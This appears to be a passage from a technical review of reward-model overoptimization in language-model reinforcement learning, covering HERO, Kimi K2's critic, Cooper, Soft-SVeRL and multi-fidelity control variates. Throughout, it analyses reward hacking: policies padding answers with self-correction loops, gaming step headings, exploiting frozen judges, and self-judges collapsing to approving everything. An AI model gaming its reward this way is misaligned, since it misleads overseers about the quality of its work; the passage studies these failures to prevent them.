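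Their method asks the judge which step each criterion concerns. It adds up the credit for each step and compares it with the credit for the same-numbered step in the other rollouts. A token $t$ in step $k$ of answer $i$ then gets the advantage

$$A_i^{(t)} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} + \frac{d_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(d_k)}{\mathrm{std}(d_k)}$$

where $r$ is mostly the verifier's verdict, with a small format term, and $d_k$ is the rubric credit for step $k$. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.5 percent with this method, 69.0 with plain rubric rewards and 67.3 with verified answers alone.

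Xie and colleagues also examined 960 answers from each model to AIME 2025 problems. They counted an answer as looping if it contained more than 20 self-correction phrases, restarted at step 1, repeated step headings or duplicated more than a tenth of its paragraphs.

| Model | Looping answers | Self-correction phrases per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.8% | 0.9 |
| Plain rubric rewards | 48.1% | 25.4 |
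| Step-wise rubric rewards | 26.5% | 14.8 |

Xie and colleagues treat the 48.1 percent looping rate as reward hacking, since visible self-correction can raise a judge's score without improving the answer. But the untrained model looped even more often, so the looping rate alone is poor evidence that rubric rewards caused the problem. The number of self-correction phrases supports their explanation better, because it rose from about one per answer to 25. Under plain rubric rewards, 24.2 percent of looping answers were correct, compared with 53.4 percent of the others. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the verifier alone, which might also have learned to correct itself more often.

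The formula doesn't fully support their claim that normalizing the two signals separately stops a rollout from gaining by exploiting the rubric. If half the answers in a group are correct, a wrong answer starts with an advantage of about −1, and a step in it with rubric credit 1.5 standard deviations above average ends up at +0.5. That is useful when the step is good, but a bad step that the judge wrongly scores highly gets the same boost. If every answer in the group fails, the rubric again supplies nearly the whole update.

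Separate normalization accounts for little of the improvement. When Xie and colleagues merged the verdict and rubric into one score but still assigned credit by step, the average fell only from 72.53 to 72.06.

Comparing each step across rollouts mattered far more. Without it, the average fell to 56.76, because a criterion that every rollout met still earned credit. The policy learned to put all its reasoning under a single "Step 1" heading, so that one step earned all the rubric credit.

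## Kimi K2 and Cooper: retraining the judge on verified answers

HERO's reward model stays the same while the policy trains against it. A developer can also retrain the reward model on verified answers from the current policy, as DeepSeek did in *DeepSeekMath*. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this continually for its language model Kimi K2 but published no comparison with a frozen reward model. Researchers at Zhejiang University made that comparison with much smaller models to test their method, Cooper.

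### Why a frozen reward model gets worse

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, and the policy gradually stops writing such answers. Better answers are also harder to judge, because they differ from each other in subtler ways than bad ones do. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a reward model agreed with people on 74 percent of comparisons between answers from early models, but on only 67 percent when the answers came from models after reinforcement learning, even though it had been trained on both kinds.

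*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found a larger loss of reward-model accuracy for chat models that developers kept updating in production. Reward models scored about 50 to 60 percent on batches of comparisons that arrived after their training, where guessing would score 50. After training on one new batch, a reward model scored 74 percent on that batch's static chats and 67 percent on its interactive ones. The policy's drift may not explain the whole loss, since preferences also differed between batches.

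The usual remedy is to collect new labels during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained a reward model and a policy together on Atari games and simulated robots, while people compared short clips of the policy's latest behaviour. Collecting all the comparisons at the start instead gave poor results. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same volley endlessly.

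*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, retraining the reward model 19 times during a run. Retraining mattered for summarization but not for simpler style tasks. Anthropic later collected comparisons from its best policies, mixed them with the old ones, and retrained the reward model and policy from scratch. To check that the gain didn't come from extra data, it compared a policy based on 44,000 early comparisons with one based on an equally large mixture of old and new. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy based on the mixture. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic and the developers of Llama 2 typically repeated this cycle weekly.

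Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using a gold reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive, even when the reward model was trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons. The first reward model was also trained on 1,000, so fresh data helped even without more of it. Keeping all the old data as well worked best. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

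Those results came from restarting the policy from its original checkpoint each round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, the policy could not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Kimi K2 and Cooper both keep training the same policy, so they depend on correcting the judge before the policy overoptimizes much against it. A verifier makes that feasible because it can label new answers immediately, while human comparisons may take a week.

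### Kimi K2's critic

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Moonshot trained it on checkable tasks, such as maths and programming, and on open-ended ones, such as creative writing. On the open-ended tasks, K2 judges its own answers, a role Moonshot calls the critic.

Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tuned K2 on preference data to act as a judge. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to an open-ended prompt, and the judge ranks them by comparing pairs against rubrics. The core rubrics cover clarity, conversational fluency and an objective tone. Two further rules, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbid answers that open by praising the user or the question and answers that explain why they are good. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of prompts.

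Moonshot keeps training the critic on K2's latest answers to checkable prompts. Kimi's launch page describes this as using verifiable rewards to improve the estimates of non-verifiable ones. Moonshot doesn't specify the loss, how often it updates the critic, or what share of training the updates take up.

Comparing pairs may itself make the critic less sensitive to changes in the policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a reward model's scores depend on which policy generated its training data, whereas an ideal pairwise preference model's would not. A pairwise judge trained on limited data can still be unreliable on unfamiliar answers.

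### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

The loop relies on the critic getting better at judging essays as it gets better at judging maths and code. This is plausible for errors that occur in both. If K2 learns to cover gaps in its reasoning with confident sentences, checked maths answers can teach the critic not to reward the confidence, and that may also help it judge research reports. But the critic can't learn from checked answers which of two poems is funnier, because that question has no answer key.

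In the earlier toy case, the exploiting answer scored 0.4 higher than the honest one. Suppose 0.3 of this comes from a weakness that also affects maths, and 0.1 from one that affects only open-ended writing. Verified training could remove the 0.3, but the exploiting answer would still score 0.1 higher. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so in a group of two the push towards the exploiting answer would be as strong as before. K2's algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the spread, so the push might shrink, depending on how Moonshot turns rankings into rewards.

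*Kimi K2* doesn't isolate the effect of updating the critic. K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on Chatbot Arena in July 2025, which is good evidence that the whole training process produced answers people liked. But Moonshot also penalized answers that exceeded a length budget and kept training on hand-picked examples, and either could have reduced exploitation of the critic. A direct test would give a frozen critic and an updated one the same recent open-ended answers, then measure which agrees more often with people.

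It is also unclear how much of the critic's training data came from reliable checks. Moonshot's "verifiable" tasks include instruction following, which a language model partly grades, and faithfulness to source documents, which a trained judge grades. If the critic was also trained on answers to those tasks, some of its labels came from other judges that a policy could exploit.

### Cooper's algorithm

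Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, update a reward model alongside the policy on maths problems. Their reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters. It reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates the probability that the solution is correct. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each problem. VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO updates the policy using those scores.
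2. Math-Verify checks the same answers. Cooper picks one at random from those that pass, as the positive example.
3. An assistant language model rewrites that answer so that it reaches a wrong result. If Math-Verify doesn't reject the rewrite, the assistant tries again. The result is the negative example.
4. VerifyRM trains on the pair to widen the gap between the two scores.

The last part uses the same loss as ordinary training on comparisons, with the positive example as the chosen answer and the negative example as the rejected one. Cooper computes this loss on VerifyRM's scores before they are converted to probabilities. If Cooper can't build a valid pair for a problem, it skips this update.

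The design relies on Math-Verify's acceptances because, as in the HERO tests, its rejections are much less reliable. In Hong and colleagues' test on 1,098 answers, half of them correct, it accepted 360, of which 96 percent were correct. It rejected 738, of which 28 percent were correct and would have been mislabelled if the rejected answers had been used as negatives. A rejected rewrite is more likely to be wrong than other rejected answers, because Math-Verify could read the original and the rewrite probably keeps its format.

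The rule never scores the policy directly, so a correct answer in an unusual format can still earn a high reward. Under HERO, the same answer would rank below every answer the verifier accepted.

However, the negatives in Cooper's pairs are not the policy's own exploits. Suppose VerifyRM gives 2 points for a confident closing sentence and 1.5 for a correct result, so a wrong answer with the sentence outscores a correct answer without it. Both answers in a Cooper pair probably contain the sentence, so training doesn't reduce its 2 points. Training instead raises the points for a correct result, and once they exceed 2, the correct answer scores higher. If the exploit spreads until no answer passes Math-Verify, there are no pairs left to train on.

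### Cooper against a frozen reward model

Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 problems and tested them on five maths benchmarks, averaging eight answers per problem.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 29.2% | 24.8% |
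| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(These averages come from the individual benchmark scores. The paper gives 38.9 percent for the frozen reward model with Qwen, which doesn't match its own five scores.)

The frozen reward model failed even though it was given the reference answer. Around step 120, the average reward it gave jumped to nearly 1 while the Qwen policy's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58 percent to below 52. The final score was 29.7 percent. Cooper's average reward stayed around 0.5, and its accuracy kept improving.

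The case for using Cooper instead of the rule alone is much weaker. Cooper leads the rule by about half a point for each policy, and on MATH500 with Qwen, half a point is 2.5 problems. Hong and colleagues report one result per setting, so a second run could reverse the order. Rounding Cooper's scores to 0 or 1 lowered the Qwen average only from 58.0 to 57.9 percent, so its graded scores added little.

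Cooper also reports VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench, a fixed set of labelled answers, which stayed near 89.7 percent throughout training. The updates did not damage the judge's general ability, but this stable accuracy is weak evidence that it resists exploitation. The frozen copy, whose score could not change during training, scored 89.4 percent on the same benchmark, and the policy still learned to exploit it. A more useful test would measure the judge's accuracy on the current policy's answers.

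Every problem in this experiment had a reference answer and the rule could check every rollout, so verification wasn't scarce. But Cooper needs only one accepted answer per problem. If half the answers pass, checking them in random order until one passes takes about two checks instead of 16, plus at least one for the rewrite. That could make the method useful when each check is slow or expensive, although VerifyRM would still need a reference answer for every problem.

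### Soft-SVeRL: a judge that shares the policy's weights

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses one 7-billion-parameter model as both policy and judge. For each prompt, another model writes a checklist of yes-or-no requirements. The policy answers the prompt, then judges whether its answer meets each requirement, and the reward depends on how many it marks as met.

The policy and the judge share weights, so an update can raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the judge more lenient. Dash and colleagues call the second outcome "always-yes collapse" because the judge ends up approving nearly every item. Without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 steps.

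They added three safeguards:

- **Repeated votes.** The model judges each item several times, which reduces noise.
- **Judge training.** The model practises judging on gold examples, which have known labels, and on replayed answers from the current policy. Replayed items have no outside check, so their labels are pseudo-labels from the model's own votes. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75 percent of votes are yes and as failed if at most 37.5 percent are. Items in between are left out.
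- **A penalty on yes votes.** The penalty applies to items that received at least one yes vote in an answer that failed the checklist as a whole.

All the trained versions below ran for 100 steps.

| Version | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.9% |
| Gold examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Gold examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.6% |
| Gold and replayed examples, 3 votes | 76.3% |
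| Gold and replayed examples, 8 votes | 77.0% |

IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences of less than a point could be due to chance. The collapsed run also lasted four times as long, which makes the comparison with it less direct. These results don't establish that the safeguards would hold for 400 steps.

The penalty applies only to answers that the judge has marked as failing at least one item, so it disappears if the judge approves everything. Replay would then label every item as satisfied, and only the gold examples could correct the judge. The penalty can also suppress correct yes votes, since an answer that meets two of three requirements may be penalized for the two it met. This may be why the smaller weight worked better.

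A separate, frozen judge with 20 billion parameters did better than any of these versions. IFEval reached 82.4 percent after 200 steps and 84.2 percent after 500, with no sign of collapse. Refreshing the judge is therefore not always necessary. Cooper's frozen judge was about the same size as its policies, while this one was nearly three times the size of its policy and judged one simple requirement at a time.

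### How often to refresh

Updating the reward model more often seems to help, with diminishing returns. The 2022 overoptimization law implies that going from one reward model per run to four helps as much as going from four to sixteen.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared several schedules using a 9-billion-parameter policy and simulated human choices. One version retrained both models from scratch after every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons. They note that shorter intervals bring larger gains, but the repeated retraining takes too much computation. Their online version avoids this by making a small update to both models after each batch of 64 comparisons.

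Even with continuous updates, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary training on 200,000. Part of that gain came from choosing informative pairs to label, so it overstates the benefit of continuous updates alone.

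Labels don't have to arrive at a steady rate. Christiano and colleagues halved the rate each time the length of the run doubled, so the second half of a run received about as many labels as the second quarter. They wanted a good reward model early while still adapting it later. A developer with a verifier could instead have the judge score each new batch before training the judge on it, and retrain the judge more often when it agrees with the verifier less often. For Kimi K2, this would measure the critic only on checkable tasks.

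### When the judge and the policy drift together

Frequent updates can also lead the judge and the policy to settle on the same mistake. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the two may converge on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. It also cites experiments with URPO, a method that trains one model as both policy and judge. In those experiments, training only on rewards the model generated itself often failed to produce a reliable judge. The survey concludes that such systems still need external human preference data.

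Kimi K2's critic started with such data, but Moonshot mentions only verified answers when describing how it was later updated. Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous, partly because they discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong". Training the critic on maths problems with a single right answer is unlikely to correct this. The critic could become more accurate on every checkable task while K2 learned to sound too certain on tasks that can't be checked.

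Detecting this requires a judge that takes no part in training. Anthropic split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the models to train the policy. The two models' scores agreed early in training and diverged later, as the policy began to exploit the model it was trained against. This method needs no new labels, but both models can learn the same bias from how people made the original comparisons. To detect a bias like K2's overconfidence, the developer would need new human ratings on ambiguous questions, kept out of the critic's training data.

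## Cheap and expensive simulators in engineering and robot control

Cooper uses slow, reliable checks to keep correcting a fast judge. Engineers have long used slow, accurate simulators to correct fast ones in a similar way. An accurate simulation of the air around a wing may take hours, while a simplified one takes seconds and has errors of unknown size. An optimizer that uses only the simplified simulator can settle on a wing that scores well because of those errors, much as a policy exploits a reward model. Engineers have theorems about when mixing the two simulators leads to a good design. A learned reward rarely meets the theorems' conditions, but those conditions are precise enough to check.

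### Optimizing a cheap model within a radius

Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, limit how far the optimizer can go on the cheap model alone. Let $f(x)$ be the expensive simulator's result for a design $x$, where lower is better, and let $a_k$ be the cheap model in round $k$. Each round has four steps:

1. Adjust the cheap model so that its value and slope at the current design $x_k$ equal those of the expensive simulator.
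2. Find the change $s$, no longer than a radius $\Delta_k$, that lowers the cheap model's result the most.
3. Run the expensive simulator on the new design and divide the actual improvement by the predicted one:

$$r = \frac{f(x_k) - f(x_k + s)}{f(x_k) - a_k(x_k + s)}$$

4. Move to the new design if its expensive result is better, and otherwise stay. Then use $r$ to set the next radius.

Typical thresholds for $r$ are 0.10 and 0.75. If $r$ is below 0.10, the next radius is a fraction of the length of the last step tried. If $r$ is above 0.75, the radius grows, up to a fixed maximum. In between, the next radius equals the length of the last step tried.

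Suppose the slow simulator returns $f(x) = 10 - 4x + x^4/4$ and the fast model is a straight line that matches the value and slope of $f$ at the current design. The search starts at $x = 0$ with a radius of 1, and it uses the ratio to decide whether to double the radius, halve it or leave it unchanged.

| Current design | Radius | Design tried | Predicted drop | Actual drop | Ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
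| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.75 | 0.94 | accept, double the radius |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | −12 | −2 | reject, halve the radius |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.08 | accept, halve the radius |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.37 | accept, keep the radius |

The second step fails because the line keeps falling after the true curve has turned upwards. The third step improves the design, so the search accepts it but still shrinks the radius because the prediction was so poor. After four trial designs, the result is 5.27, and the best possible is 5.24.

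This works because the cheap model matches the expensive simulator's value and slope at the current design. For short enough steps, the cheap model's error is therefore small compared with the improvement it predicts, so some step eventually succeeds. Under mild further conditions, the search converges from any starting point to a design where the expensive simulator's slope is zero, which is usually at least a local best. Engineers already kept steps short with "move limits", but they set these limits by intuition, and Alexandrov and colleagues knew of no convergence proof for that practice.

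The KL penalty in language-model training also limits how far the policy moves, but developers usually fix its weight in advance, without checking how well the reward model predicts real improvement. A ratio test would check this. At the peak of the gold curve in the 2022 overoptimization experiment, the ratio for a short step would have been about zero, after falling below 0.10 somewhat earlier.

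The test is harder to use with a reward model for two reasons. The first is that the slope of the proxy reward can have the wrong sign. In the toy case with an honest and an exploiting answer, raising the rate of exploitation by one point raises the average proxy reward by 0.004 and lowers the average true value by 0.01. The ratio of true change to proxy change is −2.5 for a step of any size, so the search would reject every step and keep shrinking its radius. That prevents damage but makes no progress. The theory can tolerate an inexact slope, but not one with the wrong sign, and correcting the sign takes verified answers.

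Measurements of a policy's accuracy are also noisier. An engineering simulator usually gives the same result each time, whereas a policy's accuracy is an average over random answers. If accuracy is near 50 percent and a step raises it by one point, a developer needs about 20,000 independent verified answers from each of the policies before and after the step to put the gain two standard errors above zero. The developer could therefore run the test only after large changes to the policy, or use the same prompts each time to reduce the noise.

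Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs, scores them with a fitness function, and makes new designs by varying the best ones, without using slopes. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) tested evolutionary search with an approximate fitness function on two benchmark problems. The search converged to the wrong design when the approximation had false optima, which are peaks that don't exist in the true function. Scoring a design again with the approximation doesn't help, because the error is the same every time.

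Their remedy, evolution control, uses the true function in one of two ways. It can score some of the designs in every generation, which resembles verifying part of each GRPO group, or score a whole generation at intervals, which resembles alternating between learned and verified training steps. Jin and colleagues built their framework on the second method, partly because it suits parallel computing.

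### Using the cheap source only to reduce noise

In most of the schemes so far, the cheap source helps decide which answers the policy should produce more often. With a control variate, the expensive source alone sets the direction of the update, and the cheap source only reduces noise in the estimate of that direction.

Suppose a robot averages 100 points in ten expensive trials. In a cheap simulator, it averages 140 from the same ten starting positions and 130 over thousands of other runs. The ten trials were apparently lucky by about 10 points on the simulator's scale. If one point on that scale corresponds to 0.8 points in the expensive trials, the corrected estimate is $100 - 0.8 \times (140 - 130) = 92$.

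The cheap simulator is far too optimistic, but this doesn't affect the estimate, because the correction depends only on the difference between two averages from that simulator. If a bug added 1,000 points to every one of its runs, the estimate would still be 92.

In general, let $X^h$ be the expensive result of a trial, $X^l$ the cheap result for the matching trial, and $\mu^l$ the cheap source's long-run average. For any fixed coefficient $c$, the corrected result is

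$$Z = X^h + c\,(X^l - \mu^l)$$

The bracket averages zero, whatever the cheap source measures, so the average of $Z$ equals the average of $X^h$. This is what "unbiased" means here. The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathrm{Var}(X^h) + 2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(X^h, X^l) + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X^l)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives the best coefficient, and substituting it back gives the smallest variance:

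$$c^* = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X^h, X^l)}{\mathrm{Var}(X^l)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(Z) = (1 - \rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(X^h)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two results. A correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance, while 0.9 removes 81 percent, about the same reduction as running five times as many expensive trials.

The sign of $\rho$ drops out because the formula squares it. A cheap source that is reliably wrong is therefore as useful as one that is reliably right. The toy case is an extreme example, since the proxy ranks the two answers backwards and the correlation is −1. If the policy exploits a quarter of the time, the average proxy reward is 0.7 and the average true value is 0.75. The best coefficient is 2.5. A verified honest answer then gives $1 + 2.5 \times (0.6 - 0.7) = 0.75$, and a verified exploiting answer gives $0 + 2.5 \times (1 - 0.7) = 0.75$. A single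 check gives the exact answer in either case, even though training on the same proxy would ruin the policy. (With only two possible answers, any two scores that tell them apart are perfectly correlated. Real scores are much messier.)

The estimate is unbiased only if the low-fidelity simulator's long-run average, $\mu^l$, covers the same kind of trials as the matched ones, and $c$ does not depend on the noise in the trials it corrects. In practice, people estimate both $c$ and $\mu^l$ from data, which adds some noise and can add a small bias.

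Khairy and Balaprakash (2022), in *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, brought this idea to reinforcement learning with two simulators, using it to estimate how much reward follows each action in problems with a limited number of states. Earlier methods assumed that the best achievable values in the two simulators differ by no more than a known amount, which developers usually can't verify. Their method needs only a correlation, whose size doesn't have to be known beforehand.

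### Multi-fidelity policy gradients

Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, apply the correction to the policy update itself. Their method, MFPG, builds on REINFORCE, the basic form of the reward-weighted update that PPO and GRPO refine. For a trajectory of $T$ steps, the quantity to average is

$$X = \frac{G_0\,\ell_0 + G_1\,\ell_1 + \dots + G_{T-1}\,\ell_{T-1}}{T}$$

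where $\ell_t$ is the log-probability that the policy gives to its action at step $t$, and $G_t$ is the discounted reward from that step onwards. Differentiating $X$ with respect to the policy's weights, while holding $G_t$ fixed, gives the update. Each update works as follows:

1. Run the policy a few times in the expensive environment, and record each starting state and the random numbers behind the actions.
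2. Repeat each run in the cheap simulator with the same starting state and random numbers.
3. Run the policy many more times in the cheap simulator to estimate $\mu^l$.
4. Estimate $c$ from the matched runs, averaging over recent updates, and differentiate the corrected result.

The shared random numbers in the second step make the matched runs similar, which raises the correlation. The policy chooses an action by adding random noise to a preferred action, and the shared numbers give both runs the same noise. The actions can still differ once the two simulations reach different states.

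Liu, Neary and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the gradient in the expensive environment converges to zero, so the policy reaches at least a stationary point there. The noise term in their bound on the speed of convergence is smaller by the factor $1 - \rho^2$. But the coefficient minimizes the variance of $X$, and reducing that variance doesn't guarantee that the gradient's noise falls by as much.

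The main experiments used three simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah. The cheap environment had normal physics, and the expensive one had gravity or friction between 0.5 and 5 times normal. Every method could use 100 expensive samples per update, and methods that used the cheap simulator could take up to 100 times as many cheap samples. Each setting had 20 random seeds.

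MFPG was the only method in the comparison that significantly beat training on the expensive samples alone in all eight Hopper and Walker2d settings with changes of up to a factor of two. DARC and PAR, which train on cheap data after correcting its rewards for the difference in physics, sometimes gained more than MFPG but were less consistent. On HalfCheetah, where the cheap data tended to hurt performance, MFPG did about as well as training on the expensive samples alone for changes of up to a factor of two.

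The table counts the settings in which a method's median final score was less than half the median from training on expensive samples alone. The additional settings had only five seeds each.

| Method | Collapses in 15 main settings | Collapses in 24 further settings |
|---|---|---|
| MFPG | 1 | 1 |
| PAR | 1 | 3 |
| DARC | 5 | 7 |
| Cheap simulator only | 5 | 8 |

When gravity on Hopper was five times normal, the correlation fell to almost zero, and so did the benefit of MFPG. The method gave clear improvements with 100 or 200 expensive samples per update, but made little difference above 500.

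In one test, the reward in the cheap version of Hopper was the negative of the real one. A policy trained only on that reward learned to end each episode as soon as possible, and a policy trained only on the scarce expensive samples made limited progress. MFPG did substantially better than both with the same number of expensive samples. The negative correlation was visible in the matched runs, so $c$ became positive.

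This result doesn't mean that every bad reward is safe or useful. A reversed reward contains almost all the information in the original, whereas an unrelated reward has zero correlation with it and wouldn't help. A partly exploited reward model falls between the two, and its correlation can change as the policy learns.

### Dividing a budget between the two sources

Cheap runs aren't always free, so someone has to decide how many to buy. Let $m^h$ be the number of expensive runs and $m^l$ the number of cheap ones, including the matched runs. With the best coefficient, the variance of the estimate is

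$$\mathrm{Var}(X^h)\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{m^h} + \frac{\rho^2}{m^l}\right]$$

Expensive runs reduce the part of the noise that the cheap source can't explain, and cheap runs reduce the rest. If the runs cost $w^h$ and $w^l$ each, a fixed budget buys the most precision at the ratio

$$\frac{m^l}{m^h} = \max\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{w^h}{w^l}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}\right\}$$

*Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) adapts this rule from earlier work on engineering simulations. If the correlation is 0.9 and an expensive run costs 100 times as much as a cheap one, the ratio is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.81/0.19}$, or about 21 cheap runs per expensive run. The last column below compares the resulting variance with the variance from spending the whole budget on expensive runs.

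| Correlation | Cost ratio | Cheap runs per expensive run | Variance, relative to expensive runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 20.6 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.5 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 5.8 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.8 | 105% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 3.1 | 97% |

In the top row, the best split of a budget equal to 100 expensive runs is about 83 expensive runs and 1,700 cheap ones, which gives an estimate as precise as one from about 360 expensive runs. In the fourth row, mixing the sources is slightly worse than using only the expensive one. The formula finds the best split only among plans that match every expensive run with a cheap one, so a developer should also compare that split with using only expensive runs.

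A moderate correlation therefore helps very little, even at a cost ratio of 100. A reward model could agree respectably with a verifier on a benchmark and still correlate with it too weakly to save many checks. The relevant correlation is between the two sources' contributions to the policy update, which can differ from the correlation between their scores.

### Adapting the split as the policy changes

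The correlation between cheap and expensive runs changes during training, so a fixed ratio of the two can become a poor choice. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues keep a running estimate of the correlation, with more weight on recent updates, and recompute the ratio before collecting each batch. If the computed ratio has no more cheap runs than expensive ones, the next update uses only expensive data. The method still collects matched cheap runs so that it can detect when the correlation recovers.

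They also moved from REINFORCE to PPO, which is more common in robotics and reuses each batch for several updates. On a humanoid robot walking over rough terrain, simply replacing REINFORCE with PPO increased the variance in most training iterations, sometimes more than a thousandfold. Estimates of $c$ from so few matched runs can be badly wrong, and they become outdated as PPO updates the policy.

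The final method, MFPG-PPO, re-estimates $c$ during each pass over the data. It applies the correction only if the correlation is distinguishable from zero at 90 percent confidence and the correction reduces the variance in the sample. Otherwise, it sets $c$ to zero. It also restarts the matched low-fidelity runs at regular intervals from states recorded in the high-fidelity environment, so that the two sets of runs don't drift far apart.

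Those restarts can introduce a bias. The matched cheap runs begin in states from the expensive environment, while the runs that estimate $\mu^l$ evolve freely in the cheap one. If their averages differ, the bracket in the formula no longer averages to zero. Restarting all the cheap runs from recorded states would remove this bias, but then the correction could not reduce the noise that comes from which states the few expensive runs happened to visit.

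Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues tested two versions on a humanoid and a four-legged robot, each on flat and rough ground and with four amounts of expensive data. The version with a fixed number of cheap runs beat ordinary PPO in 14 of the 16 settings and was not distinguishably worse in the other two. On the hardest task, with the three smallest amounts of expensive data, it matched the average result of ordinary PPO trained on 16 times as much data. Where policies transferred easily from the cheap simulator to the expensive one, methods that trained directly on cheap data did better.

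The version that adapts its split beat ordinary PPO in all 16 settings, but the comparison favored it. Its budget also covered about 4,000 cheap runs per update, which it could exchange for expensive runs at a rate of 10 to 1. In the smallest setting, ordinary PPO got 64 expensive runs per update, while the adaptive version would have used about 286 at a correlation of 0.9. Some of its advantage therefore probably comes from extra expensive data. A fair test would also give ordinary PPO the whole budget, enough for 473 expensive runs.

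They used the fixed-ratio version to train a real robot arm to pick up a cube, since simulation takes very few resources compared with running the robot. A policy trained in simulation started at 40.0 percent success on the real arm. After 80 updates with four real attempts each, MFPG-PPO reached 91.7 percent, compared with 55.0 percent for ordinary PPO. Each method had only three training runs, but the worst MFPG-PPO run (90 percent) still beat the best ordinary PPO run (70 percent).

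The arm's real gripper often closed on the cube later than the simulated one, so simulated and real results had a correlation of only about 0.17 when compared step by step, but about 0.6 when summed over whole attempts. In theory, the step-by-step comparison would remove 3 percent of the variance, and the sums would remove 36 percent. A process reward model could have the same problem if it rewards good reasoning a few steps too early or too late.

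### Proxies that improve with use

In the robot experiments, the cheap simulator stayed the same. In *Beyond Static Bias*, Lu, Hong and colleagues (2026) study a cheap source that becomes more accurate with use, such as a judge that improves with calibration. They use a bandit, a simple decision problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options with unknown average rewards. For each choice, the learner also chooses between a cheap and an expensive measurement.

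The analysis assumes that the expected average of $n$ cheap measurements of option $k$ differs from the true value by at most a known amount $B_k(n)$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The learner computes an upper bound on each option's value from each source. The cheap bound is the average cheap measurement, plus an allowance for random noise, plus $B_k(n)$. The expensive bound is calculated the same way from expensive measurements, but without $B_k(n)$. The learner keeps the lower of the two bounds for each option, then picks the option whose remaining bound is highest.

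A standard method switches to expensive measurements once random noise in the cheap ones falls below a threshold. The new algorithm, TACC, first checks whether a few more cheap measurements would reduce $B_k$ enough to be worthwhile. Together, these extra measurements use no more of the budget than one expensive measurement. They rule out some options that would otherwise require a number of expensive measurements that grows with the logarithm of the budget.

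Lu and colleagues tested TACC on choosing among four prompts for a language task. A weak judge provided the cheap measurement. The expensive measurement, which cost 500 times as much, compared the model's answer with a reference. The table gives the loss from choosing worse prompts, weighted by cost and averaged over 200 runs.

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| TACC | 4,023 |
| Same error bound, no extra cheap measurements | 5,201 |
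| Standard switching rule | 5,359 |
| Expensive measurements only | 5,083 |

The extra cheap measurements cut the loss by 23 percent, a difference of about three standard errors. But Lu and colleagues chose the formula by which the weak judge improved, and they gave the algorithm a valid error bound. They describe this as a stress test of the theory and don't claim that real judges improve this way. Without the extra measurements, the two mixed methods did no better than running every check.

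### What changes when the policy exploits the cheap source

The bandit's assumptions fail in several ways when a policy trains against a learned reward. A frozen reward model becomes less reliable with use, as it did in the Cooper experiment, so an error bound that shrinks with each use would be wrong. The bandit also has fixed options, but a policy keeps producing new answers and favours those the judge overrates. Retraining can improve the judge, but one update changes its scores for every answer at once, and TACC's analysis covers only improvements to one option at a time.

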